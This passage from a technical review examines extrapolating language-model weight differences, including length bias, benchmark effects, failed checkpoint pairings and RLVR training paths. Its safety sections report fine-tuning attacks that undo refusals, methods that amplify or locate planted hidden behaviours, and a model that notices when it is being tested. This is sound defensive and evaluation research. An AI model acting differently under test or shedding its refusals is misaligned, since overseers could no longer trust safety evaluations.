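The method needs no reward model, but it assumes that useful parts of the weight change make the model more confident and harmful parts make it less confident. Li and colleagues show with a two-answer example that this works when the model is already more likely to give the right answer, but that the same training strengthens the mistake when the model is more likely to give the wrong one.

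Entropy would be a poor guide for choosing a single α after preference training. In the earlier example with three possible answers, increasing α eventually puts nearly all the probability on answer C, so the largest α allowed always gives the lowest entropy, whether or not C is a good answer. SCALE limits the multipliers to a fixed range, but someone still has to choose that range.

Li and colleagues tried 42 ranges for each model, with lower limits from −6 to 0 and upper limits from 1 to 6. With the best range, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 43.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 21.9% after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and 37.5% for the best competing method. On three coding benchmarks it averaged 47.4%, compared with 43.2% for LoRA and 43.6% for the best competing method. The team chose the best range using the test benchmarks, so these scores are too favourable to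 SCALE, as the team acknowledges.

Much of the improvement in mathematics also comes from weakening or reversing the weight change. Even a range of 0 to 1, which allows no extrapolation, beat ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence for extrapolation is clearer in coding, where raising the upper limit from 1 to 6 helped all three models. For the smallest model, however, SCALE's best average beat the strongest competitor's by only 0.01 percentage points (34.72% to 34.71%).

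The distillation methods REOPD and D²-OPD also vary the extrapolation from token to token, but they do so while training a student model. SCALE is closer to what Zheng's team proposed because it adjusts the weight change after training. Nobody appears to have tested SCALE on a preference-trained model.

### Leaving the choice to the user

Users can also set the strength themselves. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) argues that values such as helpfulness are subjective, so people may reasonably want different strengths of alignment. As in decoding-time realignment, a user can choose a setting between an unaligned and an aligned version of the model, or beyond the aligned one. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* compares such a setting to a sampling temperature. To avoid running two complete models, it trains one extra layer for alignment near the bottom of the network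 and combines the aligned and reference logits at the output.

This makes the search optional, but a user who chooses too large a value can still cause a collapse, and has no development set on which to detect it. The result also depends on where the two versions are combined. When the team merged internal activations in early layers instead of output logits, the model often produced only repeated exclamation marks.

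## Length bias, training settings and losses on other tasks

The search for α sets how far to move along the weight difference, but it cannot change what the difference contains. Preference training teaches a model whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, including features other than quality. In UltraFeedback, the preferred answers average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so a model can fit some of the preferences by writing longer answers.

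Suppose Δθ is the sum of two parts: u, which makes answers more useful, and v, which only makes them longer. The extrapolated model then has weights

$$\theta_2=\theta_0+(1+\alpha)\,u+(1+\alpha)\,v$$

and no value of α changes the proportion of u to v. More training could change it, because each step computes a new direction. Zheng and colleagues make the same point less formally, warning that extrapolation can also amplify "spurious features" that the model has learned.

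### Training on pairs sorted by length

To test this, the team trained another model for 10% of the usual steps, but first sorted the preference pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, which gave the short run a strongly length-biased sample. The average rewards on the development prompts were:

| Training pairs | As trained | Extrapolated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sample | 3.59 | 5.82 | 2.23 |
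| Sorted by length difference | 4.62 | 4.69 | 0.07 |

Before extrapolation, the length-biased model scored much higher than the ordinary model, and it even beat the ordinary model with twice as much training, which scored 4.37. The reward model apparently also gives higher scores to longer answers, at least up to a point, and the length-biased model learned to write them from the biased sample within about 48 steps. Extrapolation then added almost nothing to its score.

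The length-biased direction is worse than the ordinary one, since the best model along it scores 4.69, compared with 5.82 along the ordinary direction. The missing gain therefore can't be explained entirely by the model having already reached the peak along its line. A trained checkpoint's score depends on both how good its direction is and how far training has moved along it. The peak score depends mainly on the direction, so it is the better guide for anyone who plans to extrapolate.

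### More epochs, higher learning rates and other optimisers

Zheng and colleagues tested whether stronger training settings could match extrapolation, as they should if extrapolation only made up for training steps that were too few or too small. The model trained on 20% of the data had a reward of 4.37, which extrapolation raised to 6.08. Training on the same data for two or three epochs (passes over the data), or for one epoch at a higher learning rate, improved on 4.37 but didn't reach 6.08. Extrapolating these models didn't reach 6.08 either, and even a small α made their answers longer without much improvement in reward. The team attributes this to overfitting, again most likely to length.

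The comparison shows that extrapolation isn't simply a substitute for a larger learning rate. However, it doesn't include a run with a smaller β, which would be the most direct test of the weaker-penalty explanation. If training already comes close to the optimum for β = 0.01, more epochs at the same β cannot reach the optimum for β = 0.0029, but extrapolation with α = 2.5 roughly can.

Of the optimisers the team compared, AdaGrad produced the weakest trained model (reward 3.42) but the best extrapolated one (6.25 at α = 15). AdaGrad divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients, so its steps keep shrinking during training. AdamW, the default, uses a running average of recent squared gradients instead of the sum, so its steps shrink much less.

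This difference probably explains the large α. If the two runs had the same learning rate, schedule and number of steps, and the gradients stayed about the same size, AdaGrad would have moved the weights roughly a fifth as far as AdamW. Extrapolation multiplies this movement by 1 + α, which is 16 for AdaGrad and 3.5 for AdamW, a ratio of 4.6. Both extrapolated models would then lie about the same distance from the SFT checkpoint, as the best models from runs of different lengths seem to.

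Distance doesn't explain AdaGrad's slightly higher peak. Early steps have more effect under AdaGrad, and they happened near the SFT checkpoint, before the model could overlearn much. That would fit the team's account of overfitting, but a lead of 0.17 from one run could also be chance.

### Why a fifth of the steps beat the full run

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the 20% model succeeds because it was trained on about the right amount of data. They argue that with 5% or 10% of the data, the direction of the weight difference is still inaccurate. With 40% or more, the model has begun to use length as a shortcut, which extrapolation amplifies.

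Some of the evidence fits this. The answers of the 40% model and of the models trained for extra epochs grew much longer at very small values of α. In the sorted-pairs experiment, a length-biased direction almost eliminated the gain.

But that experiment changed which pairs the model was trained on, not how long it trained. The explanation assumes that in ordinary training a model learns to prefer length later than it learns quality, and a model that learned a strong length preference in 48 steps is not good evidence for that. The fully trained model also had a higher length-controlled win rate after extrapolation than the 40% model, 20.2% against 16.6%, when it should have done worse if the bias kept building up.

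The extrapolated 20% model also seems wordier than the extrapolated full run, since only the 20% model's raw win rate exceeds its length-controlled one.

The 20% model's lead may also need little explanation, because it shrinks to within the noise once the fully trained model is extrapolated too. Length bias can clearly spoil the direction of extrapolation, and it probably did some damage in the 40% run, but the evidence that it made the 20% run better than the full one is weak.

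### Losses on other tasks

The two main versions of the paper differ on the alignment tax. The 2024 version reports scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests that Hugging Face ran for open models. It concludes that extrapolation slightly improves these scores overall and generally preserves the model's underlying abilities. The 2025 version states that extrapolation usually increases the tax.

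The 2024 appendix gives the results for each test, and they are more mixed than the average suggests. GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics word problems, TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions, and MMLU tests general knowledge:

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average change, all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zephyr-7b-alpha | 14.0 → 28.3 | 57.9 → 60.9 | 61.4 → 60.6 | +2.7 |
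| zephyr-7b-beta | 11.4 → 27.3 | 57.4 → 58.3 | 61.1 → 61.0 | +2.8 |
| starling-7b-alpha | 62.3 → 61.6 | 46.3 → 46.4 | 64.7 → 64.6 | −0.1 |
| starling-7b-beta | 66.6 → 65.7 | 55.5 → 57.2 | 65.1 → 65.3 | +0.3 |
| snorkel-7b | 36.1 → 34.8 | 69.6 → 69.8 | 60.7 → 60.9 | −0.1 |
| llama3-8b-iter | 67.3 → 59.6 | 62.2 → 64.0 | 66.4 → 66.3 | −0.7 |
| internlm2-1.8b | 30.4 → 31.2 | 42.2 → 42.4 | 46.9 → 46.6 | 0.0 |
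| internlm2-7b | 27.1 → 30.5 | 56.6 → 58.3 | 58.4 → 57.9 | +0.7 |
| internlm2-20b | 61.3 → 62.8 | 54.8 → 56.3 | 66.4 → 66.1 | +0.4 |
| tulu-2-dpo-7b | 27.3 → 26.7 | 55.9 → 59.6 | 52.0 → 52.0 | +0.8 |
| tulu-2-dpo-13b | 38.3 → 38.8 | 59.0 → 63.7 | 57.7 → 57.5 | +1.2 |
| tulu-2-dpo-70b | 62.6 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 70.0 | 69.8 → 69.6 | +0.3 |

The average score over all models and tests rises by 0.7 points. All of that gain comes from the TruthfulQA scores, which rise for every model, and from the GSM8K scores of the two Zephyr models. The other 58 changes average slightly below zero.

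The Zephyr models' gains on GSM8K probably don't reflect better arithmetic. Zephyr-7b-beta gained 15.9 points from an α of only 0.1. If the score were linear in the weights, preference training would have raised it by 159 points, on a test with a maximum of 100. The small weight change may have made the model finish its answers in the format that the scoring program expects, or the two evaluation runs may have differed in some way. Without the two Zephyr models, GSM8K scores fall by an average of 0.8 points.

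The drop in llama3-8b-iter's GSM8K score, from 67.3 to 59.6, is too large to be sampling error, since the benchmark has 1,319 test problems and the standard error of the difference is below 2 points. Extrapolation also raised the model's MT-Bench score by 0.37, so someone who chose the extrapolated model for that gain would get one that solves about 100 fewer GSM8K problems.

MMLU fell for nine models and rose for two, in each case by less than a point. The first-order argument predicts small losses on a task that preference training harms. If training lowered a score by 2 points, extrapolation with α = 0.5 should lower it by about 1 more. The appendix doesn't list scores for the SFT checkpoints, so readers can't check whether each change continues one that began in training. The 2025 statement is therefore more plausible as a general rule. The 2024 table shows mostly small losses, with occasional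 large ones, at the values of α used for released models.

### Extrapolating a safety-trained model

The most detailed behavioural test of extrapolation concerns safety training. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to teach Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then looked for a way to preserve the refusals during later fine-tuning. The model refused all 100 harmful requests before it was fine-tuned on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, but complied fully with 52 of them afterwards.

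Their method, low-rank extrapolation, splits the weight difference of each matrix into simple patterns ordered by size and extrapolates only the largest. They kept six patterns out of several thousand because adding those six to the starting model restored the refusals. With α = 1.25, the number of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning on Dolly fell from 52 to 7, and the number that succeeded after fine-tuning on 100 deliberately harmful examples fell from 63 to 9.

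The team also extrapolated the whole weight difference, which is what ExPO does. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5:

| Model | Helpfulness | Clarity | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned checkpoint | 2.08 | 2.16 | 2.50 |
| Whole difference, α = 1 | 1.60 | 1.90 | 2.10 |
| Whole difference, α = 1.25 | 1.53 | 1.80 | 1.93 |
| Six largest patterns, α = 1.25 | 1.79 | 2.09 | 2.33 |

Every extrapolated model was worse than the aligned one. When the whole weight difference was extrapolated, some refusals shrank to a bare "No" at α = 1, and the answers became nonsense at α = 1.25. Extrapolating only the large patterns in the difference delayed this breakdown to α = 1.5. Perin and colleagues suggest that the small patterns are mostly noise, which extrapolating the whole difference also amplifies.

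These losses are compatible with the AlpacaEval gains. The DPO run lasted three epochs at ten times Zephyr's learning rate, so an α of 1 probably moves the weights much further here than it would for Zephyr. The team also trained on a dataset meant to make models harmless as well as helpful, so it is unsurprising that moving far in that direction produces terse refusals. They give no helpfulness scores for the whole difference at α between 0.1 and 0.5, where ExPO usually works for finished models.

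Extrapolation doesn't reliably protect refusals, either. In one attack, fine-tuning the model on ten examples that taught it to be absolutely obedient led to 84% of harmful requests succeeding, averaged over three runs. Extrapolating the whole difference with α = 0.5 reduced the success rate to 51%, but α = 1 made no difference. Extrapolating six patterns with α = 0.5 raised the rate to 98%, while α = 1.25 gave an average of 42%, from individual runs of 12%, 38% and 77%. The best setting, 100 patterns and α = 1, reduced it to 7%.

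### Amplifying rare unwanted behaviour

Preference training can also weaken refusals. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that OLMo 2 7B learned during DPO to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced the behaviour to particular training examples and greatly reduced it by removing them and retraining. Without that filtering, the weight difference includes the harmful compliance, and extrapolation would probably strengthen it along with the other changes.

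Safety researchers use this effect deliberately. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) samples text from the same extrapolated logits as decoding-time realignment, but does so to find undesired effects of training. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries. With α = 0.3, it did so once in 30, and the answers were still coherent.

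Another experiment tested OLMo 2 1B at different points in reinforcement learning. The finished model complied with a mildly harmful request about once in 100 tries. The checkpoint from 5% of the way through the run refused all 50,000 times, but when amplified with α = 20, it complied once in 25 tries.

Both strengths are close to values that Zheng selected for ExPO by search. The rates may differ under ExPO, because Goodfire amplified logits and ExPO extrapolates weights, but the two methods should behave similarly for small changes. A search based on average reward would probably miss such behaviour, just as it can miss occasional answers that never end.

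Sampling settings may make such jumps sharper. Both experiments sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. A token just below this cut-off never appears, but a slight amplification can lift it above. The ExPO experiments on AlpacaEval used a similar cut-off of 90%.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use extrapolation to estimate the rates of failures that fine-tuning has made very rare, such as writing code that leaks a secret through its running time. They extrapolate in reverse, from the fine-tuned model back past the original model, until the failure is common enough to count. Over part of this range, the logarithm of the failure rate follows a roughly straight line, which they extend back to estimate the rare rates. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three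 of rates measured directly.

The straight line is an empirical regularity, and it bends once failures become common. Where it holds, extrapolation changes the rate of a behaviour exponentially. If preference training raises the rate of a bad behaviour from 1 answer in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, extrapolation with α = 0.5 would raise it to about 1 in 3,200, and α = 2.5 to about 1 in 32. If training made the behaviour rarer, extrapolation would make it rarer still at the same pace.

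Anyone who has both checkpoints could look for such traits before extrapolating. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run both models over ordinary web text and list the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most often. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking, for example, may favour the word "cake" even in unrelated text. When researchers had planted hidden biases in the models, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. Because the method doesn't rely on generated text, it can detect changes so faint that they would appear in samples only when α is large enough to make the output incoherent.

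Perin's team extrapolated only the largest patterns in the weight difference. This low-rank extrapolation would remove noise but could amplify unwanted traits. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* finds that behaviours planted by fine-tuning are concentrated in the single largest pattern of each matrix's weight difference, which low-rank extrapolation would keep.

### Refusal, sycophancy and calibration

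Zheng and colleagues did not measure refusals, harmlessness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or calibration in either version of their paper. In the 2024 version, they say only that models need additional safety training before real-world use. In Liu's experiments with two DPO models, the harmlessness gains were measured with scoring models built on the same dataset as the training pairs. Perin and colleagues counted harmful requests that succeeded, so a model that answers "No" to everything would get a perfect safety score. They report no test of whether an extrapolated model also refuses harmless requests.

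The nearest evidence on sycophancy comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Anthropic amplified the logit differences between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both its predecessor and an earlier snapshot, using α = 1 in the published examples. The amplified model was blunter, and sometimes began its reply to a mistaken user with a "reality check". Anthropic suggests that training against sycophancy, if extrapolated too far, might make a model rude. The amplified model was also more likely to remark that it was being tested, and often did so earlier in its answer. This could distort safety tests of extrapolated models, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

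For preference-trained models, extrapolation could instead increase sycophancy. If the people or models that labelled the data favoured agreement, the weight difference would include some shift towards sycophancy, which extrapolation would amplify. The benchmarks used for ExPO would probably not penalise this, because their judge may also score agreement highly.

A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%. Extrapolation will tend to worsen calibration. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and preference training raises the probability of one from 60% to 70%. Extrapolating the log-probabilities gives 78% at α = 1 and 88% at α = 2.5. The model still prefers the same answer, so it is no more accurate than before, but its probabilities now overstate its accuracy.

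## Which pairs of checkpoints cannot be extrapolated

In most of the experiments so far, the second checkpoint came from preference training that started at the first. The extrapolation rule doesn't require this. It runs on any two models with the same layout, and publishers release many such pairs, such as an old and a new version of the same chat model. Zheng and colleagues tried several of these combinations and found five pairs that did not benefit:

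| Pair | Relation between the two models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 → Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Pretrained model and its SFT version | Lower reward, missing end tokens |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 → v0.2 | SFT models from different pretrained models | Collapse |
| OpenChat 3.5 → OpenChat 3.5-0106 | Two SFT models from the same pretrained model | No gain |
| Gemma 7B IT → Gemma 1.1 7B IT | Two RLHF models from the same pretrained model | No gain |
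| OpenChat 3.5-0106 → Storm-7B | Before and after three rounds of iterative DPO | Collapse, even at α = 0.1 |

For the first four pairs, they varied α from 0.1 to 0.5 and used a reward model to score the answers to the UltraFeedback development prompts.

### What the weight difference contains

The collapse of the two Mistral Instruct models is the easiest to explain. Write each model's weights as those of its pretrained model, B, plus the change s made by fine-tuning. The weight difference is then

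$$\Delta\theta=(B_2-B_1)+(s_2-s_1)$$

If two checkpoints come from different pretrained models, extrapolation multiplies the difference between those pretrained models, which has nothing to do with preferences. Zheng and colleagues add that the two models lack mode connectivity, so even interpolating between their weights may produce models that don't work.

When both versions come from the same pretrained model, the B terms cancel and the extrapolated model has weights

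$$\theta_2=B+(1+\alpha)\,s_2-\alpha\,s_1$$

The rule strengthens the newer version's training and undoes part of the older version's. Anything both versions learned in the same way appears equally in s₁ and s₂, so its strength doesn't change. That probably includes much of what makes either model useful. Only the differences between the runs grow, and these may come from a change of dataset or the random order of the examples as much as from any improvement.

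With the OpenChat models, extrapolation failed because of the pairing, not the checkpoints themselves. Starling-7b-alpha was trained from OpenChat 3.5 and Starling-7b-beta from OpenChat 3.5-0106, and both improved when extrapolated from their own starting points. Pairing the two OpenChat models with each other gave no gain.

### Why a higher score does not mean an uphill line

Zheng and colleagues suggest another way to see why extrapolation fails for separately trained versions, with the models as points on a map and the reward as the height of the ground. The older model is on the west side of a hill at height 60, and the newer one is on the east side at height 70. A straight line from the older model to the newer one crosses the top and is already going down when it reaches the newer model, so continuing along it leads to lower reward.

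Suppose the height along the line is 60 + 90γ − 80γ², where γ = 0 is the older model and γ = 1 the newer one:

| Older model | Midpoint | Newer model | α = 0.1 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 85 | 70 | 62.2 | 47.5 | 15 |

The newer model scores 10 points higher than the older one, so the first-order formula predicts a score of 75 at α = 0.5. The true score is 15, because the slope at the newer model is negative.

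This problem is less likely when one checkpoint was trained from the other. Training starts at θ0 and moves in directions that raise the score, so the score usually rises at first along the line from θ0 to θ1. It starts to fall before θ1 only if training has gone past the point where the score peaks. If the two models were trained separately, no such process links the direction of the line between them to changes in the score.

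The team offer this picture as speculation, but anyone with two checkpoints can test it by averaging their weights and scoring the result. If the average scores higher than both models, the score peaks somewhere between them and extrapolation will probably lower it. An average that scores between the two doesn't show whether extrapolation will help, as with the "finished" curve earlier.

### Two ways to extrapolate the same driving model

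The traffic-scenario study mentioned earlier, *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, comes close to a controlled test of this explanation. It fine-tuned one pretrained model, which predicts vehicle paths, into two experts. The "adversarial" expert's reward gave dangerous traffic a weight of 0.9 and realism 0.1, and the "realism" expert's reward reversed the weights. Blends of the two experts tended to score above a straight line between the experts' scores, so the reward curved like a hill, which fits its sharp drop beyond either expert.

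The authors then subtracted the pretrained model's weights from each expert's to get a "preference vector", and extrapolated by adding multiples of these vectors instead. This was much more stable and let them push the adversarial reward and the realism penalty further in a controlled way.

Write Δ_adv and Δ_real for the two vectors and θ_ref for the pretrained model. Going past the adversarial expert by α then gives:

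| Method | Resulting weights |
|---|---|
| Along the line from the realism expert | θ_ref + (1 + α)Δ_adv − αΔ_real |
| Along the adversarial expert's own vector | θ_ref + (1 + α)Δ_adv |

The methods differ only in the term −αΔ_real, which removes part of the other expert's training. The more stable method is the ordinary extrapolation rule, with the pretrained model as θ0. The same expert could therefore be extrapolated from the model it was trained from, but not from the other expert.

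The difference seems to come more from the direction in which the weights move than from how far they move. The angle between the two vectors was less than 90 degrees. If they were also equally long, then at α = 0.5 the first method would end between 1 and 1.6 vector lengths from the pretrained model, and the second would end at 1.5.

The experiment used a motion-prediction model and the same kind of reward for training and evaluation, so it gives little indication of how large a gain to expect from a language model. Extrapolation outside a trained range can also be stable. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of models that write code, interpolation traded program correctness against efficiency, and extrapolation continued the same trade-off. The stable range was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model than for a 32-billion-parameter one, and at one extreme the smaller model mostly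 made formatting errors. But ExPO attempts to make the model better overall, which is harder than continuing a trade-off.

### Storm-7B

Storm-7B is harder to explain because it was trained from the checkpoint it is paired with. Starling-7b-beta was trained from the same checkpoint and improved at α = 0.5, so the cause must be how Storm-7B was trained.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe this training in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. The first round used existing answers from a public dataset. The next two followed the usual iterative procedure, with new answers from the current model, but added a penalty on long answers.

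| Checkpoint | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5-0106 | 17.7% | 1,376 | 72.0 |
| Round 1 | 29.4% | 2,058 | 73.7 |
| Round 2 | 42.1% | 1,938 | 66.4 |
| Round 3 (Storm-7B) | 50.5% | 2,045 | 65.8 |

The reference model changed every round, so the KL constraint never held the final model near the original one. Storm-7B's win rate was 32.8 points higher than the starting checkpoint's, while Starling-7b-beta's was only 8.1 points higher. The premise that preference training changes a model only slightly looks doubtful here.

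But models trained over several rounds can still benefit from extrapolation. Snorkel-7b and llama3-8b-iter also went through iterative DPO, and both improved at α = 0.3. An α of 0.1 is a small step even for Storm-7B. If its three rounds moved the weights about equally far in the same direction, this step would extend the training by less than a third of a round.

However, the rounds may not have moved the weights in the same direction. Each round used new answers, and the objective changed when the length penalty was added. Extrapolation follows the straight line from the first checkpoint to the last, which can differ a lot from the direction of training at the end. For example, after three equal steps, each turned 45 degrees to the left of the one before, the line from start to finish points 45 degrees away from the last step.

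A bent path could explain why extrapolation brings no gain, but it doesn't seem enough to explain a collapse at α = 0.1. Storm-7B may already have been close to producing overlong, repetitive answers. When Liu and colleagues ran the same three rounds without the length penalty, the average answer grew to about 5,600 characters, and the long answers contained meaningless repetition. The penalty kept Storm-7B's answers near 2,000 characters, but the reward still favoured longer ones. Even a small extrapolation along the combined weight change from all three rounds could upset the balance between the penalty and the reward.

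Noise in the weight difference, which Perin and colleagues suggested as a cause of breakdown in their safety-trained model, is a less likely explanation for Storm-7B. Its developers used LoRA, which limited each round's change to a weight matrix to a rank of at most 128, compared with several thousand in full fine-tuning.

Extrapolating from the second-round checkpoint instead of OpenChat would help distinguish these explanations. The shorter line should work better if the bend in the path is the problem, but both lines should fail if Storm-7B is close to breakdown in any case.

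### From a pretrained model to its SFT version

Extrapolating from the pretrained Mistral model past its Instruct version failed. Zheng and colleagues think this is because SFT doesn't optimise for human preferences, so the weight difference between the two models probably doesn't point towards higher reward.

This explanation is incomplete. SFT teaches a model to answer requests, which almost certainly raises the reward on chat prompts by a large amount. By the first-order argument of 2025, extrapolation should then raise it further. Extrapolation more likely failed because SFT had already produced most of the reward gain it could. Once a model reliably answers in the right format, pushing the same change further can only disrupt that behavior.

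The missing end tokens also suggest that the weights had moved too far for the linear approximation to hold. SFT teaches a model to stop when its answer is complete, so if the logits changed linearly, extrapolation would make the end token more likely wherever SFT had done so. SFT can easily move the weights too far, since its learning rate in the Zephyr recipe was forty times that of DPO.

*Extrapolation Merging*, released in March 2025, nevertheless reports gains from extrapolating between pretrained and SFT models. The small changes described earlier for Llama 3 8B and Mistral NeMo come from this paper, which also tested two Chinese-language setups with larger gains. The procedure has four steps:

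1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on about 52,000 example answers written by GPT-4, and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Score the checkpoints on five benchmarks and keep the best two.
3. Extrapolate each of them from the pretrained model with α from 0.1 to 0.5, and keep the best two results.
4. Average the weights of these two extrapolated models, trying nine different proportions, and keep the best blend.

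The average scores over the five benchmarks were:

| Model | Pretrained | Better SFT model | Better extrapolated model | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 59.15 | 68.10 | 70.92 | 71.33 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 64.40 | 69.61 | 71.76 | 72.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.62 | 41.60 | 42.20 | 42.83 |
| Mistral NeMo (12B) | 42.19 | 48.58 | 48.79 | 49.09 |

All four averages rose, but for both Qwen models one benchmark accounted for most or all of the gain. The best extrapolated Qwen2-7B model, with α = 0.5, scored 58.3% on GSM8K, up from 41.6% for the SFT checkpoint it came from. Its other four scores changed by about a point or less, and these changes cancelled out. The better of the two extrapolated Qwen1.5-14B models improved from 70.3% to 80.2% on GaoKaoBench, a set of Chinese university entrance exam questions, which accounts for about four fifths of the gain in its average.

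As with the two Zephyr models, the GSM8K gain may not reflect better arithmetic. The pretrained Qwen2-7B scored only 22.3%, compared with 56.0% for the pretrained Llama 3 8B and 61.2% for the older Qwen1.5-14B, although it easily beat Qwen1.5-14B on two tests of knowledge in Chinese. Qwen2-7B probably wrote many of its answers in a form that the scoring program could not read. If so, fine-tuning mainly taught it to format its answers properly, but ended before it had fully learned to do so. Extrapolation would then have carried that change further.

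### Whether the two results conflict

The two teams measured different things. Zheng's reward model scored complete answers to chat prompts, so rambling or failing to stop would lower the score. Several of the benchmarks in *Extrapolation Merging* consist largely of multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer correctly even if it is bad at ending long answers. A model could therefore get a lower reward but do better on these benchmarks.

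The fine-tuning in *Extrapolation Merging* may also have been much lighter than Mistral's. It used a single dataset of moderate size, whereas Mistral's developers trained their Instruct model for public release. The paper doesn't give the learning rate or the number of steps, so this is an inference. If it is right, the same α moved the weights a shorter distance in *Extrapolation Merging*, and the SFT models had more left to learn.

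*Extrapolation Merging* also chose its settings on the same benchmarks it reports, which favors its results. This could account for the gains of 0.6 points for Llama 3 and 0.2 for Mistral NeMo, and for much of the further gain from merging, which was less than a point for every model. It can't account for the Qwen results, because a rise of 16.6 points on GSM8K is far outside the noise. Of the eight SFT checkpoints extrapolated in the paper, four improved at every α tried, and only one, from Mistral NeMo, improved at none.

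The results are therefore compatible. Extrapolating from a pretrained model past its SFT version can raise a score that fine-tuning was still improving, but there is no evidence that it makes a better chat model. Running Zheng's reward model on the extrapolated Qwen models and counting the answers that never end would test this directly.

*Extrapolation Merging* also contains evidence that extrapolation moves each score further in the direction fine-tuning moved it. In a separate test with gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, fine-tuning raised the HumanEval score, and extrapolation raised it by up to another 2.4 points before it fell. Fine-tuning had lowered the scores on GSM8K and on MBPP, another set of programming problems, and extrapolation lowered both further at every α. Fine-tuning also lowered Qwen2-7B's score on CMMLU, a test of knowledge in Chinese, by about 2.4 points, and extrapolation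 lowered it by another 0.8. Mistral NeMo did not follow this pattern on GSM8K, where fine-tuning raised its score by more than 7 points and extrapolation then lowered it slightly.

In *OPDArena*, the best value of α for SFT was negative in many cases, which suggests that SFT had moved the weights too far. Moving them part of the way back could keep much of the gain on the trained task while restoring accuracy on other tasks. Accuracy on other tasks also began to fall at a smaller scaling factor for SFT changes than for reinforcement learning changes.

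Subtracting an earlier checkpoint from the same fine-tuning run, instead of the pretrained model, may avoid part of the problem. Tao and colleagues did this, and their extrapolated SFT models improved in most runs. By that checkpoint the model had presumably learned the basic format of an answer, so the weight difference contained mostly what it learned afterwards. This requires a saved intermediate checkpoint, which publishers of SFT models seldom release.

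## Extrapolating reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

Subtracting an earlier checkpoint of the same run works well only if the run keeps moving the weights in much the same direction. SFT often doesn't, but several teams reported in 2025 and 2026 that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) moves them in a much more consistent direction.

RLVR trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming problems with tests. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each problem and the program gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

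$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones. A correct step in a wrong answer therefore gets the same penalty as the mistake that made the answer wrong.

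*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, by Tianle Wang, Jiayu Liu and colleagues, reports that one run takes about 2,000 GPU hours, compared with 12 for Zephyr's DPO training. Because RLVR runs take so much compute, most work on extrapolating them aims to skip the later part of a run and still match the model that the full run would have produced, whereas ExPO aims to improve on a finished model.

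### How straight the training path is

Wang and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout a run and fitted a straight line to each weight's value against the training step. They measured the fit by R², the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for, and left out weights that never changed. These are some of their runs:

| Run | Median R² | Weights with R² above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
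| GRPO, 1.5B model, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 0.845 | 79% |
| The same, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 0.835 | 76% |
| The same, plain gradient descent instead of AdamW | 0.810 | 73% |
| REINFORCE++, another algorithm, 1.5B model | 0.732 | 71% |
| GRPO, Qwen3-8B | 0.868 | 82% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 1.5B model | 0.426 | 26% |

Across twelve reinforcement learning runs, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, the median R² ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. The outputs also changed steadily. The team had the starting model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and tracked the log-probability of each token in those fixed solutions during training. For these log-probabilities, the median R² was 0.83 in the first run in the table. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while tokens inside calculations hardly changed.

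An R² of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds, because a weight that took random steps would still have an average R² of about 0.44. A random walk tends to move away from its starting point. The reinforcement learning runs are well above that figure, so they do show real drift, while the SFT run is close to it. The SFT run isn't a clean control, though, since it used a different dataset and a learning rate a thousand times higher.

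A high R² also doesn't mean that the weights move at a constant speed. If a weight's distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps, a straight line still fits it with an R² of 0.96. But the distance only doubles between steps 300 and 1,200, whereas a line through the start and step 300 predicts that it quadruples. *PRISM* (2026) found this kind of slowing in two model families over 960 steps of reinforcement learning. Most of the weight change came in the first 200 to 400 steps, and the distance from the start then levelled off.

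### Why reinforcement learning might move in a line

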